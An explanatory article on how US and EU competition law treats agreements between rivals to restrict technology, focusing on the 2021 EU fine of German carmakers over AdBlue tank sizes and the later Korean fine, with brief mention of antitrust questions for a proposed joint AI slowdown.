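# Agreements between competitors to hold back technology, and how antitrust law has treated them

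## What competition law forbids rivals to agree

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, stops firms from making private agreements in place of competing. Its best-known cases are about prices, but a smaller group is about competitors that agree to limit a technology, delay it, or build it to a common standard. In 1969 the US government sued American carmakers over their joint handling of anti-smog equipment. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, fined German carmakers for agreeing on small tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that helps to clean diesel exhaust. Other similar agreements have gone unpunished, and Congress has passed laws to protect some of them. The issue has recently reached artificial intelligence, where a September 2026 proposal for a joint slowdown soon drew a lawsuit.

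Most of these cases fall under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, or Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties. Both provisions cover agreements between a supplier and a customer as well as those between competitors, but agreements between competitors, which lawyers call horizontal, are treated much more harshly.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

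Section 1 outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would forbid two people to form a partnership, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, notes in its overview of the law. Courts therefore decided long ago that only unreasonable restraints are illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) sets out the two ways a plaintiff can show that a restraint is unreasonable.

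Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements without examining their effects, because such agreements almost always restrict competition and reduce output. The FTC includes in this category plain arrangements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Antitrust Crime* (2023), a primer for investigators, it is no defence that the resulting prices were reasonable, that the deal prevented cutthroat competition, or that the scheme failed.

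Because the rule is so blunt, judges are slow to extend it. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reserved it for kinds of restraint with which courts have "considerable experience" and which they could confidently expect to strike down in nearly every instance. A pact to hold back a technology is not on the FTC's list, but a promise not to make something is easy to describe as a promise to restrict output, which is close to the rule's central purpose. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a court could readily treat a joint pause by AI developers as an output restriction. The first dispute in such a case is likely to be over whether that description fits.

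Everything else goes down the long route, the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The burden of proof moves back and forth in three steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint.
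3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

*Alston* involved all three steps. The NCAA, which governs American college sport, capped what colleges could give their athletes. The athletes proved that the caps held down their compensation in a market where they had nowhere else to sell their labour. The NCAA answered that fans value college sport partly because it differs from the professional game. The trial court partly accepted this, finding that unlimited cash payments might blur the difference. But the athletes then showed that colleges could preserve the difference without capping education-related benefits such as tutoring or graduate scholarships. The trial court struck down the caps on those benefits but left the limits on other pay standing, and the athletes did not challenge those remaining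 limits in the Supreme Court.

Few plaintiffs get that far. A brief by 65 professors, which the Court cited, counted 897 rule-of-reason decisions since 1977 and found that 809 of them ended at the first step. A defendant who escapes the per se rule therefore usually wins. Market share matters a great deal. The Court recalled a case about a van company's joint venture with about 6% of its market, where a cut in output would have sent customers to the other 94%. The leading firms of an industry can't rely on that argument when they make an agreement. *American Express* also notes that courts do not always require a plaintiff to define the market precisely when competitors have agreed not to compete in some respect. If a restraint is clearly harmless or clearly harmful, a judge may take a "quick look" and approve or condemn it on little evidence.

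Only benefits to competition count at the second step, so a defendant who argues that the agreement serves public safety or some other social good has a harder case to make.

### Article 101 of the EU treaty

The European text sets out a prohibition and then an exception to it. Article 101(1) bans agreements between undertakings (businesses) that have as their "object or effect" the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition. The same ban covers decisions by associations of undertakings, such as trade bodies, and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement.

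The word "or" in "object or effect" does a lot of work. A restriction by object is an agreement harmful enough by its nature that the authority need not prove any actual effect. For all other agreements the authority has to establish the effect. So far this resembles the American division between the per se rule and the rule of reason. The resemblance ends at Article 101(3), which is open to "any agreement", including one that restricts competition by object. The firms can save their agreement if they prove that it meets four conditions:

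1. It contributes to improving production or distribution, or to promoting technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to those aims.
4. It does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

An agreement that fails any one of these conditions is void. In principle, European defendants can always try to justify their agreement, which an American price-fixer cannot do, but the conditions are strict. "Indispensable" is a stricter requirement than anything in the American test. In *Alston*, the Court stressed that US law does not require firms to use anything like the least restrictive means. The fourth condition is a particular problem for agreements that cover a whole industry, since a large benefit does not make up for failing it.

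### Agreement and parallel conduct

Neither provision applies to a firm that acts entirely on its own, so much depends on what counts as an agreement. The threshold is lower than most people would guess.

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, make most of the boilers sold in a country, and each has a cleaner burner ready that would add €100 to the price. Alder shelves its burner because its research suggests that few customers would pay. Birch notices that Alder's catalogue has no cleaner boiler, concludes that it can save the money too, and shelves its own. Customers get no cleaner boiler, but neither firm has broken Section 1 or Article 101. Lawyers call this parallel conduct, meaning that rivals act alike without having agreed to. *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, traces the American position to a 1954 Supreme Court decision, under which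 parallel action is lawful even when each firm knows how the other is likely to respond. In *Bell v Twombly* (2007), a case about telephone companies, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a case should be dismissed before trial if the plaintiff can allege only that rivals behaved alike, without further facts that point to an agreement.

A signed contract to keep both burners off the market until 2030 would be an agreement, and an easy one to prove. A remark over dinner at a trade fair ("we'll wait if you will") and a nod would also be an agreement. Prosecutors have to establish what the Justice Department's primer calls "a meeting of the minds or mutual understanding". They can do so with a witness who was at the table or with circumstantial evidence, such as a run of contracts that rivals seem to have won in turn. Where the per se rule applies, the agreement is itself the offence, so Birch would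 still have committed a crime if it nodded and then launched its burner anyway.

Suppose Alder's chief executive tells a newspaper that Alder will hold its burner back if Birch does the same. This is only an invitation, but if Birch's chief executive publicly accepts, the two firms have an agreement, even though they have never met in private. The leading American case is *Interstate Circuit* (1939). The legal publisher Quimbee recounts in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* that the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to film distributors with two demands they had to meet for the chain to keep showing their films. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired. The Justice Department still relies on this reasoning. The law firm Arnold & Porter's newsletter *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports the Department's view that firms act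 in concert when they show that they accept an invitation to act together.

The case is harder if Birch says nothing and keeps its burner off the market. Birch may have accepted the invitation, or it may have made the same calculation as before on its own. A court would look for evidence that Birch's choice made no sense unless Alder was waiting too. If Birch ignores the invitation, Section 1 does not apply, but Alder may still have broken the law. The Justice Department describes a paving contractor who proposed to his largest competitor that each stay out of two of the other's states. He pleaded guilty to attempted monopolisation, an offence under Section 2 of the Sherman Act that one firm can commit alone.

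Finally, Alder and Birch might swap their launch plans every quarter without promising each other anything. Each would then know that it could hold back the burner for three more months without losing a sale, which is why exchanges of sensitive information worry enforcers. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other what they charged particular customers. The U.S. Supreme Court found a violation even though they had not agreed to keep to any price. It distinguished an older case in which a trade association had circulated average costs without identifying the parties to any sale. That distinction is now less safe to rely on. According to Arnold & Porter, the Justice Department argued in two court filings of early 2026, about turkey and frozen potato producers, that even exchanges of aggregated data can harm competition, and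 that routing them through an outside service makes no difference. The Department took no position on whether the producers had broken the law. Courts generally judge a bare exchange of information under the rule of reason, so the content of the exchange and the firms' market power both matter.

A single promise can involve both a firm's own decision and an agreement with a rival. Felstead gives an example from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without that rival's consent, which would make the arrangement one between two parties.

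### Why innovation and quality count

The agreement to hold back the burners in the example does harm because customers never get the chance to choose them, even though the burners have no effect on the price of an ordinary boiler. A firm that fears a rival's better product has a reason to spend money on improving its own. Once the two firms have agreed to wait, each can save that money without the risk of being overtaken.

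The European treaty's examples of forbidden agreements expressly include those which "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" (Article 101(1)(b)). Section 1 has no such list, but American courts reach a similar result because *American Express* counts "decreased quality" as direct evidence of harm, alongside higher prices and lower output. The FTC also describes keeping quality up as one of the basic aims of antitrust law. Arnold & Porter reports that in January 2026 a federal judge blocked a merger of two makers of heart devices in a market where no product had yet received regulatory clearance. Merger law has its own statute and test, but the decision shows that there can be competition to restrain while products are still in development.

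### Who can act, and what they can impose

In the United States, both government agencies and private parties can bring a case. The Justice Department can sue or prosecute under the Sherman Act, and the FTC can challenge the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general enforce state antitrust laws and can also sue under federal law, as several did alongside the federal government against American Express in 2010. Private parties who have suffered a loss can sue for three times that loss (treble damages) and can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct.

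These powers are independent of one another, so a firm may still face a case even if a friendly administration declines to pursue it. In March 2026 the Justice Department settled its monopolisation case against the concert company Live Nation mid-trial. More than 30 states continued without it, according to Arnold & Porter.

The maximum criminal penalty is $100 million for a company, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. A court can raise the fine to twice the conspirators' gain or the victims' loss if that comes to more than $100 million. Every breach of the Sherman Act is a felony, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, reserves criminal charges for "naked" restraints such as price fixing, which courts condemn per se. How a court would classify an agreement therefore also affects whether anyone risks prison.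 One investigation into air fares and air freight led to charges against 22 airlines and 21 executives and to more than $1.8 billion in fines, by the Justice Department's count. Private plaintiffs can also use a conviction as evidence in their own suits for treble damages.

The Commission leads enforcement in the EU, investigating suspected cartels and fining the companies involved. It offers leniency to cartel members that come forward, as The Student Lawyer's *EU Competition Law* explains, so every party to a secret agreement has to worry that another will report it. Article 101 applies to businesses and carries no prison term.

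These rules don't forbid every agreement between rivals to hold something back. In *Alston* the Supreme Court observed that the clubs in a sports league have to agree on how many players may take the field, since otherwise there would be no match to sell. Suppose that the new burner in the Alder and Birch example sometimes leaks carbon monoxide, and the two firms agree to keep it off the market until someone has devised a reliable test for the fault. The wording of their promise and the length of the delay could be the same as in the first agreement, and customers would still be waiting for a cleaner boiler. What distinguishes a cartel from useful cooperation when rivals agree to hold something back?

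## The German carmakers fined for agreeing on small AdBlue tanks

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler had reported the cartel and paid no fine. Case AT.40178 resembles Alder and Birch's agreement to shelve their cleaner burner, but is less clear-cut. The German firms had worked on the cleaning technology together, they put it into their cars, and they never carried out the most concrete thing they agreed on. This was the first time the Commission had fined a cartel purely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or market sharing.

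### Tank size, range and consumption

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides (NOx), a family of poisonous gases that help to form smog and fine particles. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) deals with them after they leave the engine. The system sprays AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust stream, and in a catalytic converter the nitrogen oxides turn into nitrogen and water. Within limits, more AdBlue means cleaner exhaust. The fluid has its own tank, which has to last until the next refill, so three quantities depend on one another:

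tank size (litres) = AdBlue consumption (litres per 1,000 km) × refill range (thousands of km)

Carmakers prefer a small AdBlue tank that rarely needs refilling. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an economic study of the cartel, estimates that each extra litre of tank adds about €42 to the cost of a car and takes up 0.9 litres of boot space. Refilling was inconvenient because the AdBlue pumps at filling stations were designed for lorries, and the manufacturers feared that an extra chore would drive buyers to petrol cars. They therefore planned for tanks that would last until the annual service. A small tank can last that long only if the car uses little AdBlue.

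At a meeting on 25 June 2009, the three groups agreed to use tanks in Europe that would give a range of 10,000 km. They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km, so for most manufacturers the agreed range meant a tank of 8 to 10 litres.

If one of them had then decided to clean the exhaust more thoroughly by injecting 1.5 litres per 1,000 km, a 10-litre tank would have run dry after less than 6,700 km, and keeping the 10,000 km range would have required 15 litres. According to the Polish edition of the decision's official summary, the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the companies knew that larger doses could clean beyond the legal standard in some real driving conditions, but would require either bigger tanks or more frequent refills. By agreeing on tank capacity, they were therefore indirectly agreeing on how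 clean the exhaust could be.

### What the companies agreed and what they built

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, reached the agreement through regular technical meetings called the "circles of five". Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?*, a legal commentary, links the work on SCR to EU emission limits of 2007, which the carmakers had to meet over the following years. The strictest of these, Euro 6, cut a diesel car's permitted NOx emissions from 0.18 to 0.08 grams per kilometre. Nobody objected to the rival firms' engineers working together on a system to meet it.

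The Commission's case concerned other things the companies agreed and discussed in the meetings. In 2011 they confirmed that they would move to smaller tanks in the medium term, and they kept coordinating planned sizes and ranges until 2014. They shared the tank size, range and assumed consumption of different models. They also discussed whether to launch models that met new limits before those limits took effect.

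The carmakers expected AdBlue consumption to rise as the law grew stricter, and they let one another know that they would not try to exceed the required standard. The Commission calls exceeding the standard "over-fulfilment". Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said the firms had indicated to each other "that none of them would aim at cleaning above the minimum standard" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter*, 2021).

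The infringement ended on 1 October 2014, when the companies met and confirmed that they would not be able to agree on a uniform tank size.

The European Commission conceded that smaller tanks save weight, and therefore fuel and CO2, and free up space in the car. It also accepted that the talks concerned technical matters, not prices, costs or quantities. It acknowledged that the companies never introduced a uniform tank size or range, and that their actual tanks stayed much larger than the ones they had discussed. This fits market data from Alé-Chilet and colleagues, who found AdBlue tanks of 8 to 38 litres in European cars, with an industry average of about 16.

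### Why a failed agreement was still illegal

The European Commission did not have to find harm, even if nobody built the small tanks, because it treated the conduct as a restriction by object. Its competition department wrote to the companies on the day of the decision, *Case AT.40178* (2021), and described the conduct as "by its very nature capable of restricting competition" over tank size, refill range and NOx cleaning beyond the legal requirement. Article 101(1)(b) of the treaty, which refers to technical development, supported that view.

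In its press release, reposted by a transatlantic chamber of commerce as EACCNY's *Antitrust*, the Commission found that the firms had "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct". Without the talks, each carmaker would have had to plan for the possibility that a rival would launch a diesel that went further between AdBlue refills or was far cleaner in a road test. Once BMW knew what tank, range and consumption Daimler had in mind, and had heard that Daimler did not intend to beat the standard, it had less to worry about, even if the firms never agreed on a tank size.

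On this theory, a legal standard is a minimum, and companies should compete to do better than it requires. One carmaker can sell a car that just meets an emission limit while another sells one that emits half as much, and they can compete for customers on that difference. Rivals who agree to do no more than the law requires are agreeing not to compete beyond that point. Before 2021, a compliance officer might well have thought such an agreement was safe because it only committed the companies to obeying the law.

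The Commission maintained that the cartel affected characteristics that matter to customers. This is easy to believe of refill range, because drivers notice an extra trip to the garage, but harder to believe of nitrogen oxide emissions, because cleaner exhaust mostly benefits the people who breathe it. Alé-Chilet and colleagues found no statistically significant sign in the sales data that buyers valued an SCR system or a bigger AdBlue tank, and they note that dealers did not usually display tank sizes.

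Vestager seemed to recognise this when she said that "all citizens", and not only drivers, must be able to trust carmakers to compete on reducing emissions (Autocar Pro, *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*). That extends the usual account of harm beyond customers. Because the Commission found a restriction by object, it didn't have to show that any buyer would have paid for cleaner exhaust. The weak demand in the data doesn't settle whether buyers would have paid. They can hardly choose a car for a difference that nobody advertises, and the firms that had told each other they would not pursue it took about half of the industry's sales revenue.

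The companies would probably have struggled to show that the restriction was indispensable, as Article 101(3) requires, because any of them could have fitted a small tank on its own. The savings in weight and CO2 might have counted as a benefit under that article, but the companies gave up the chance to argue for an exemption when they settled.

### The carmakers' defence

BMW defended itself publicly in the BMW Group's *Statement on European Commission’s ongoing antitrust proceedings* (2019), issued the day it received the charges. It said that the whole industry had known about the talks, and that the German carmakers' association had explained the idea of smaller tanks at a conference in Brussels in June 2009, the same month as the agreement. According to BMW, small tanks would be practical only if drivers could refill them easily, so the manufacturers were also talking to the oil industry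 about pumps. BMW said it fitted larger tanks when it became clear that the pumps would not arrive in time.

After the fine, BMW's spokesman Rebstock said in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that most of the company's vehicles had two AdBlue tanks, that an additional catalytic converter kept their consumption low, and that the talks had no influence on its product decisions. By this account, BMW was guilty of "excessive transparency" that disadvantaged nobody.

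Much of this may be true, and the Commission accepted the part about larger tanks. The argument about pumps also has some merit. An oil company won't install pumps for cars whose needs it can't predict, and a carmaker can't rely on small tanks until the pumps exist, so some discussion is necessary. In its letter, the Commission did not object to discussions about supply as long as the firms shared their data in anonymous and aggregated form. But an oil company planning pumps needs an estimate of total demand, which doesn't require Daimler to know the tank size of a particular BMW or carmakers to reassure one another that they will clean their exhaust no better than the law demands.

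The openness of the talks is a weaker defence for BMW, because announcing a price cartel does not make it lawful. By BMW's own account, the association explained the plan for smaller tanks in Brussels, but BMW does not claim that anyone told the public about the understanding on over-fulfilment.

The claim that the talks changed nothing is not a defence because, as Wolters Kluwer points out, firms infringe Article 101 by object whether or not they carry out their agreement. In the settlement, BMW had also acknowledged its participation and liability, whatever it told the press.

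### How the Commission calculated the fines

To calculate the fines, the European Commission started with each group's sales of new diesel cars with SCR in 2013, the last full year of the cartel. It took 16% of that figure and multiplied it by 5.27, the cartel's length in years (1,925 days). It then added another 16% of the sales figure as an "entry fee", a one-off surcharge meant to deter firms from joining a cartel even briefly. Before any reductions, each group's fine therefore came to 100.3% of its 2013 sales of those cars.

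The Commission then cut every fine by 20%, because it had never before punished a cartel under Article 101(1)(b) alone, and by a further 10% because each group settled. BMW had not applied for leniency, so its fine should be about 72.2% of its relevant sales (100.3% × 0.8 × 0.9). Dividing €372.8 million by that percentage gives sales of roughly €516 million. This figure is inferred from the published steps and does not appear in the official summary.

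| Step | Working | BMW, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant sales in 2013 (inferred) | | 516 |
| Amount for duration | 16% × 5.27 | 435 |
| Entry fee | 16% | 83 |
| Basic amount | | 518 |
| After the reduction for novelty | less 20% | 414 |
| After the reduction for settling | less 10% | 373 |

Volkswagen paid €502.4 million, after a 45% leniency reduction for the evidence it supplied. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million. Daimler had come forward on 9 December 2015 and Volkswagen on 4 July 2016, well before the Commission's inspectors visited the companies in October 2017. (Alé-Chilet and colleagues put both applications after the inspections, but the official summary gives the dates.)

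A relevant turnover of €516 million is tiny for a company with revenues of €99 billion in 2020. It is so low because it reflects 2013, before Euro 6 took effect, when few cars had SCR. By Alé-Chilet and colleagues' count, the three groups introduced an average of 12 SCR models a year before 2014 and 137 a year afterwards. If the meetings had continued for another two or three years, the same formula would probably have produced a far larger fine. Under this method, firms that coordinate before a technology goes on sale pay less than firms that coordinate once it is selling, although the early decisions may matter more.

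BMW complained that the Commission had applied the standards for classic cartels to a new kind of conduct, with only a modest discount on the fine. The complaint was reasonable about the entry fee, which, according to Wolters Kluwer, the fining guidelines provide for price fixing, market sharing and limits on output. But the guidelines as a whole cover every kind of infringement, and the companies could have seen from the treaty that their conduct might be illegal. The Commission gave this last reason for limiting the discount to 20%.

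### The charges that fell away

The original accusations were much wider than the final decision. Auto Express' *EU accuses BMW, Daimler and VW of emissions collusion* reported in 2019 that the Commission suspected the companies of coordinating their AdBlue dosing strategies, tank sizes and refill ranges from 2006 to 2014. It also suspected them of agreeing to delay particle filters for petrol engines. In the final decision, the infringement begins in June 2009 and the accusation about petrol filters is dropped. According to BMW, the Commission also dropped an allegation that the companies had jointly developed software to restrict AdBlue dosing. BMW had set aside about €1.4 billion when the charges arrived, and was able to release around €1 billion of it in May 2021.

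The filters trap soot from direct-injection petrol engines. BMW answered the charge by saying that legislators were debating particle limits at the time and the carmakers were working out a common position to present to them. It said the filters were immature and added weight and CO2, so the industry wanted rules that left the choice of technology open. The Commission dropped the charge because it thought the evidence was too weak to prove an infringement. It did not accept BMW's argument, so the outcome gives firms little assurance that they can lawfully agree to delay a filter.

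In February 2021 the Commission formally offered the companies a settlement, a shorter procedure in which a company admits its part in a cartel in return for the 10% discount. All three accepted, so no court tested the new theory. A judge might have asked whether engineers' discussions of tanks that nobody built were harmful enough by nature to need no proof of effects. The wording of Article 101(1)(b) would have helped the Commission, but it had few past decisions to rely on. Cleary Gottlieb recalls an earlier investigation of two chemical companies, Honeywell and DuPont, over their cooperation on a refrigerant for car air conditioning. In 2014 the Commission suspected that the cooperation had limited technical development, among other things, but it closed the case in 2017 after the complainants withdrew.

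### Whether the cars even met the standard

The AdBlue case is separate from the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, although both involved some of the same companies and the same gases. The Volkswagen scandal concerned defeat devices, software that detects a laboratory test and cleans the exhaust properly only during the test. The Commission found no indication that the carmakers had coordinated the use of such devices, and it did not decide whether their cars met EU emission standards.

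Road tests cast doubt on the idea of over-fulfilment. In independent tests examined by Alé-Chilet and colleagues, SCR diesels that had passed Europe's old laboratory test emitted three times the legal limit on the road on average, and nearly three-quarters of the models exceeded it. The study estimates that a typical car would have needed a tank about 13 litres larger to stay within the limit in ordinary driving. The economists suspect that the Commission framed the case around over-fulfilment because member states are responsible for checking cars against emission rules. This framing also let the Commission prove its case without proving that any car was illegal. The Commission's account and the economists' are partly compatible, because the standard applied in the laboratory, and a car could meet it there while polluting heavily on the road.

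The study offers a different explanation of why the firms talked at all. In a price cartel each firm needs the others, because a firm that raises its price alone loses customers. A small AdBlue tank makes a car cheaper to build and leaves more room for luggage, so a firm gains by fitting one on its own. It gains less if its rivals do the same. Why would it want them to join in? The economists' answer is that it fears punishment for polluting, and fears it less in company. If a firm would not cut its tank alone but is willing to do so together with its rivals, then:

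expected penalty alone − expected penalty together ≥ profit alone − profit together > 0

They suggest several reasons why acting together might have helped the carmakers. A single brand with unusually small tanks could attract an inspector's attention, and honest competitors losing sales to it would have a motive to report it. Shared blame does less damage to each firm, and a government may hesitate to punish a whole national industry. By their estimate, acting together reduced the three groups' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million.

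They also put numbers on who won and who lost:

| Effect of the cartel | Low estimate, € billion | High estimate, € billion |
|---|---|---|
| Profits of the three groups | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| Other carmakers' profits | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Car buyers | +0.52 | +1.97 |
| Health damage from NOx | −2.18 | −7.89 |
| Net effect | −1.57 | −5.57 |

The gap between the columns comes from different guesses about what would have happened without the cartel. For the low estimate, the economists assume that the German firms would have matched other carmakers' AdBlue doses. For the high estimate, they assume that the whole industry would have met the limit on the road. In both cases they also assume that the cartel made tanks smaller, which BMW denies and the Commission never tried to prove. The direct evidence for this is modest, since the German groups' tanks were on average about 8% smaller than other makers',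 relative to fuel consumption. The tanks on the market were also much larger than those in the 2009 agreement, so the billions in the table are best read as what the collusion would have cost if it worked roughly as the economists assume.

The study puts the fine at €2.7 billion and concludes that this was enough to make up for the harm to welfare. That was the amount before reductions, and it covers the low estimate of the net loss but not the high one. The companies had to pay €875 million, which is about twice the model's highest estimate of their gains but little more than half its lowest estimate of the net loss to society.

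### Claims for damages

Anyone who suffered a loss from the cartel can sue in national courts, where the decision is binding proof that the conduct took place and was illegal. Daimler's immunity from the fine gives it little protection in such suits. In 2021, Wolters Kluwer considered these follow-on claims very likely.

A claimant would still have to show a loss, which is much harder than in a price cartel, where the buyer paid too much. If the economists are right, the average buyer of a car with an AdBlue tank gained as much as €332, and the losers were people with bad lungs who may never have owned a diesel. A driver might instead claim for the inconvenience of refilling too often, but would then have to prove that the tank would have been even larger without the talks. BMW's insistence that the discussions never affected its cars did not help it against the fine, but it could be a serious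 defence against a claim for damages.

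## What the same carmakers were allowed to do together

The Commission raised no objection to much of what the carmakers' engineers did together. On the day of the fines, its competition department sent the carmakers a letter that listed eight other parts of their cooperation on SCR and explained why it would not investigate them further. According to the press release reprinted by EACCNY, the Commission offered this guidance because the case was so novel. Hirst (2021) reported in *EU guidance to German carmakers on tech cooperation to be made public* that Vestager had promised to publish the letter for other industries that work together on green technology.

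The same firms were working on the same exhaust system in all eight cases, so those cases must differ from the tank agreement in what the firms agreed to do.

### The eight items

The joint dosing software looks like the riskiest of the eight because the dose affects how clean the exhaust is. But the European Commission's competition department pointed out that the carmakers had built only a platform, and that each manufacturer separately entered the data needed to use it in a given model. Two cars running the same program could therefore emit very different amounts of nitrogen oxides. The department also saw no sign that the platform "as such" made SCR less effective.

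The carmakers had also decided to focus their joint development on liquid SCR, the kind that uses AdBlue. This comes closer to holding back a technology, because the firms chose one route together and left others aside. The department accepted it because each firm remained free to develop and sell other types of SCR or a different method of removing nitrogen oxides. BMW did so to some extent, since the additional catalytic converter that Rebstock mentioned works by storing nitrogen oxides.

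Third, the carmakers jointly prepared "charge sheets" for SCR parts. The term is apparently a literal translation of the German *Lastenhefte*, the lists of requirements that a buyer gives its suppliers. The sheets set minimum quality requirements, and any carmaker could demand more. They also covered parts that did not appear to determine how well the system worked.

The carmakers did agree on a single design for the filler neck, the opening through which the driver pours in AdBlue. The department approved because every bottle and pump would then fit every car, which saved money and had no apparent effect on exhaust cleaning. It gave similar reasons for accepting talks on quality standards for AdBlue, which let producers sell one fluid for all diesel cars with liquid SCR. Neither argument applies to tank size, because a filler neck has to fit a nozzle that another company makes, but the same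 pump can fill a 10-litre tank and a 30-litre one.

The carmakers had also discussed how a car should warn its driver to refill in time. The department doubted that customers choose a diesel for its refill warning, and thought a standard warning could help people who switch cars. The first reason is a little awkward for the Commission, because economists who studied the cartel found no clear sign that buyers cared about tank size either. The letter cites no sales data to show that customers compare refill ranges but not warnings, so the distinction, though plausible, rests on the department's judgement.

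The last two items were discussions about matters outside the car. The carmakers could discuss building up the AdBlue supply network they needed to sell SCR diesels, provided they pooled their demand data anonymously. They could also prepare a common position on future emission laws, as long as they used it only to influence legislation and not to coordinate their market conduct. For example, they could jointly tell lawmakers that a proposed limit was too strict, but they could not agree to do no better than the limit lawmakers adopted.

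### What the reasons have in common

The department gave the same reason for accepting four of the eight items (the software, the filler neck, the parts specifications and the fluid standard): it saw no indication that the common element made SCR less effective. The tank agreement did not meet that test.

A benefit to customers was not enough to make up for limits on exhaust cleaning. The Commission conceded that small tanks save weight and space, which drivers may well value more than a standard filler neck. Compatibility counted in favour of the neck because standardising it did not appear to reduce cleaning.

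The carmakers' freedom to pursue alternatives independently mattered most for liquid SCR, where it was the only reason the department gave. It was enough for the department that they were legally free to do so, since none had promised not to. The department did not ask whether any of them was likely to. Three firms that pool their engineers on one technology may have little money or staff left for another, and each can see that its rivals are in the same position.

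Suppose the carmakers had agreed in 2009 that every AdBlue tank would hold at least 15 litres. That would cover the agreed range even at a high dose, and a firm that wanted to clean more thoroughly could fit a larger tank. Much like the parts specifications, the agreement would set a common minimum and no maximum. It would still do some harm. At the economists' estimate of €42 a litre, going from 10 litres to 15 would add about €210 to the cost of a car, and no carmaker could compete by avoiding that expense. A firm with a system that used unusually little AdBlue would have to fit a larger tank than it needed, which would reduce the reward for inventing such a system. A minimum for cleaning performance would avoid this problem, because each firm could decide how to reach it. Either minimum would become a version of the original offence if the firms also let one another know that they would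 not exceed it.

Suppose an industry association collects forecasts of AdBlue demand and publishes only the total. If BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen together expect to need 60 million litres, and BMW's own share is 15 million, BMW learns that the other two need 45 million between them. If only BMW and Daimler take part, BMW can work out Daimler's forecast exactly, even though the published figure is an aggregate with no names attached. A total that also covered other manufacturers would reveal far less, but the department did not specify how many firms a total has to cover.

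The reasons can also go out of date. If one carmaker developed a system that automatically ordered AdBlue and had a bottle delivered to the driver's home, the carmaker might well advertise the feature. Customers would then compare refill warnings, and an agreement to keep them all alike would be harder to defend.

### How much protection the letter gives

The department's director-general, Olivier Guersent, signed the letter, which ends by saying that it gives the department's views and is not a Commission decision. Its main promise is that the department "sees no reason to further investigate" the eight items on the information it had, which is not a finding that they were lawful.

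Even this much guidance was unusual. According to the law firm Reed Smith, businesses in the EU normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements comply, and for many years the Commission declined to help them. It became more willing during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it issued several "comfort letters" to firms that wanted to cooperate on scarce supplies. The Commission can also formally decide that the competition rules do not apply to an agreement, but Reed Smith wrote in 2021 that this option had played no role in practice.

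A company with a comfort letter can be fairly confident that the department that wrote it will not pursue the matter. A judge hearing a damages claim may disagree with the department, and the letter has no authority outside the EU.

### Korea and Turkey

On 9 February 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission announced a provisional fine of 42.3 billion won (about $33.5 million) on the German carmakers over their AdBlue dosing software. Lee's *Fair Trade Commission imposes 40 billion KRW fine on Mercedes-Benz, BMW* reports that Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volkswagen agreed at a meeting in Stuttgart in September 2006 to adopt software with two injection modes, and later sold cars that used it. (Daum News' *German carmakers fined over emissions collusion* puts the meeting in June 2006.) A Korean official said that a single-mode system is designed to inject as much AdBlue as possible, while the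 dual mode adds a kind of "switch" that reduces consumption. The firms wanted to use less fluid so they could fit smaller tanks.

The Korean authority concluded that the agreement had prevented research into dosing methods that might have removed the most nitrogen oxides. KED Global's *S.Korea to fine German carmakers for alleged R&D collusion* lists penalties of 20.7 billion won for Mercedes-Benz, 15.7 billion for BMW and 6 billion for Audi. The authority had not punished collusion over research and development before. It described environmental performance as a key element of competition, alongside price and quantity.

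This is hard to reconcile with the first item in the European letter. The Korean authority also fined BMW for something very similar to the dosing charge that, by BMW's account, the European Commission dropped. The words "as such" may explain the difference. European officials accepted a shared platform that each firm filled with its own data, whereas Korean officials objected to a particular function that the firms had agreed to put into it. Lee does not report whether the carmakers agreed only that the software would have a switch, or also agreed when it would operate and how far the dose would fall. If they settled those details together, the European reasoning would not clear them either, because the common element would have limited how well the system cleaned. If each firm chose its own settings, the two authorities disagreed about how much a shared function restricts the firms that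 use it.

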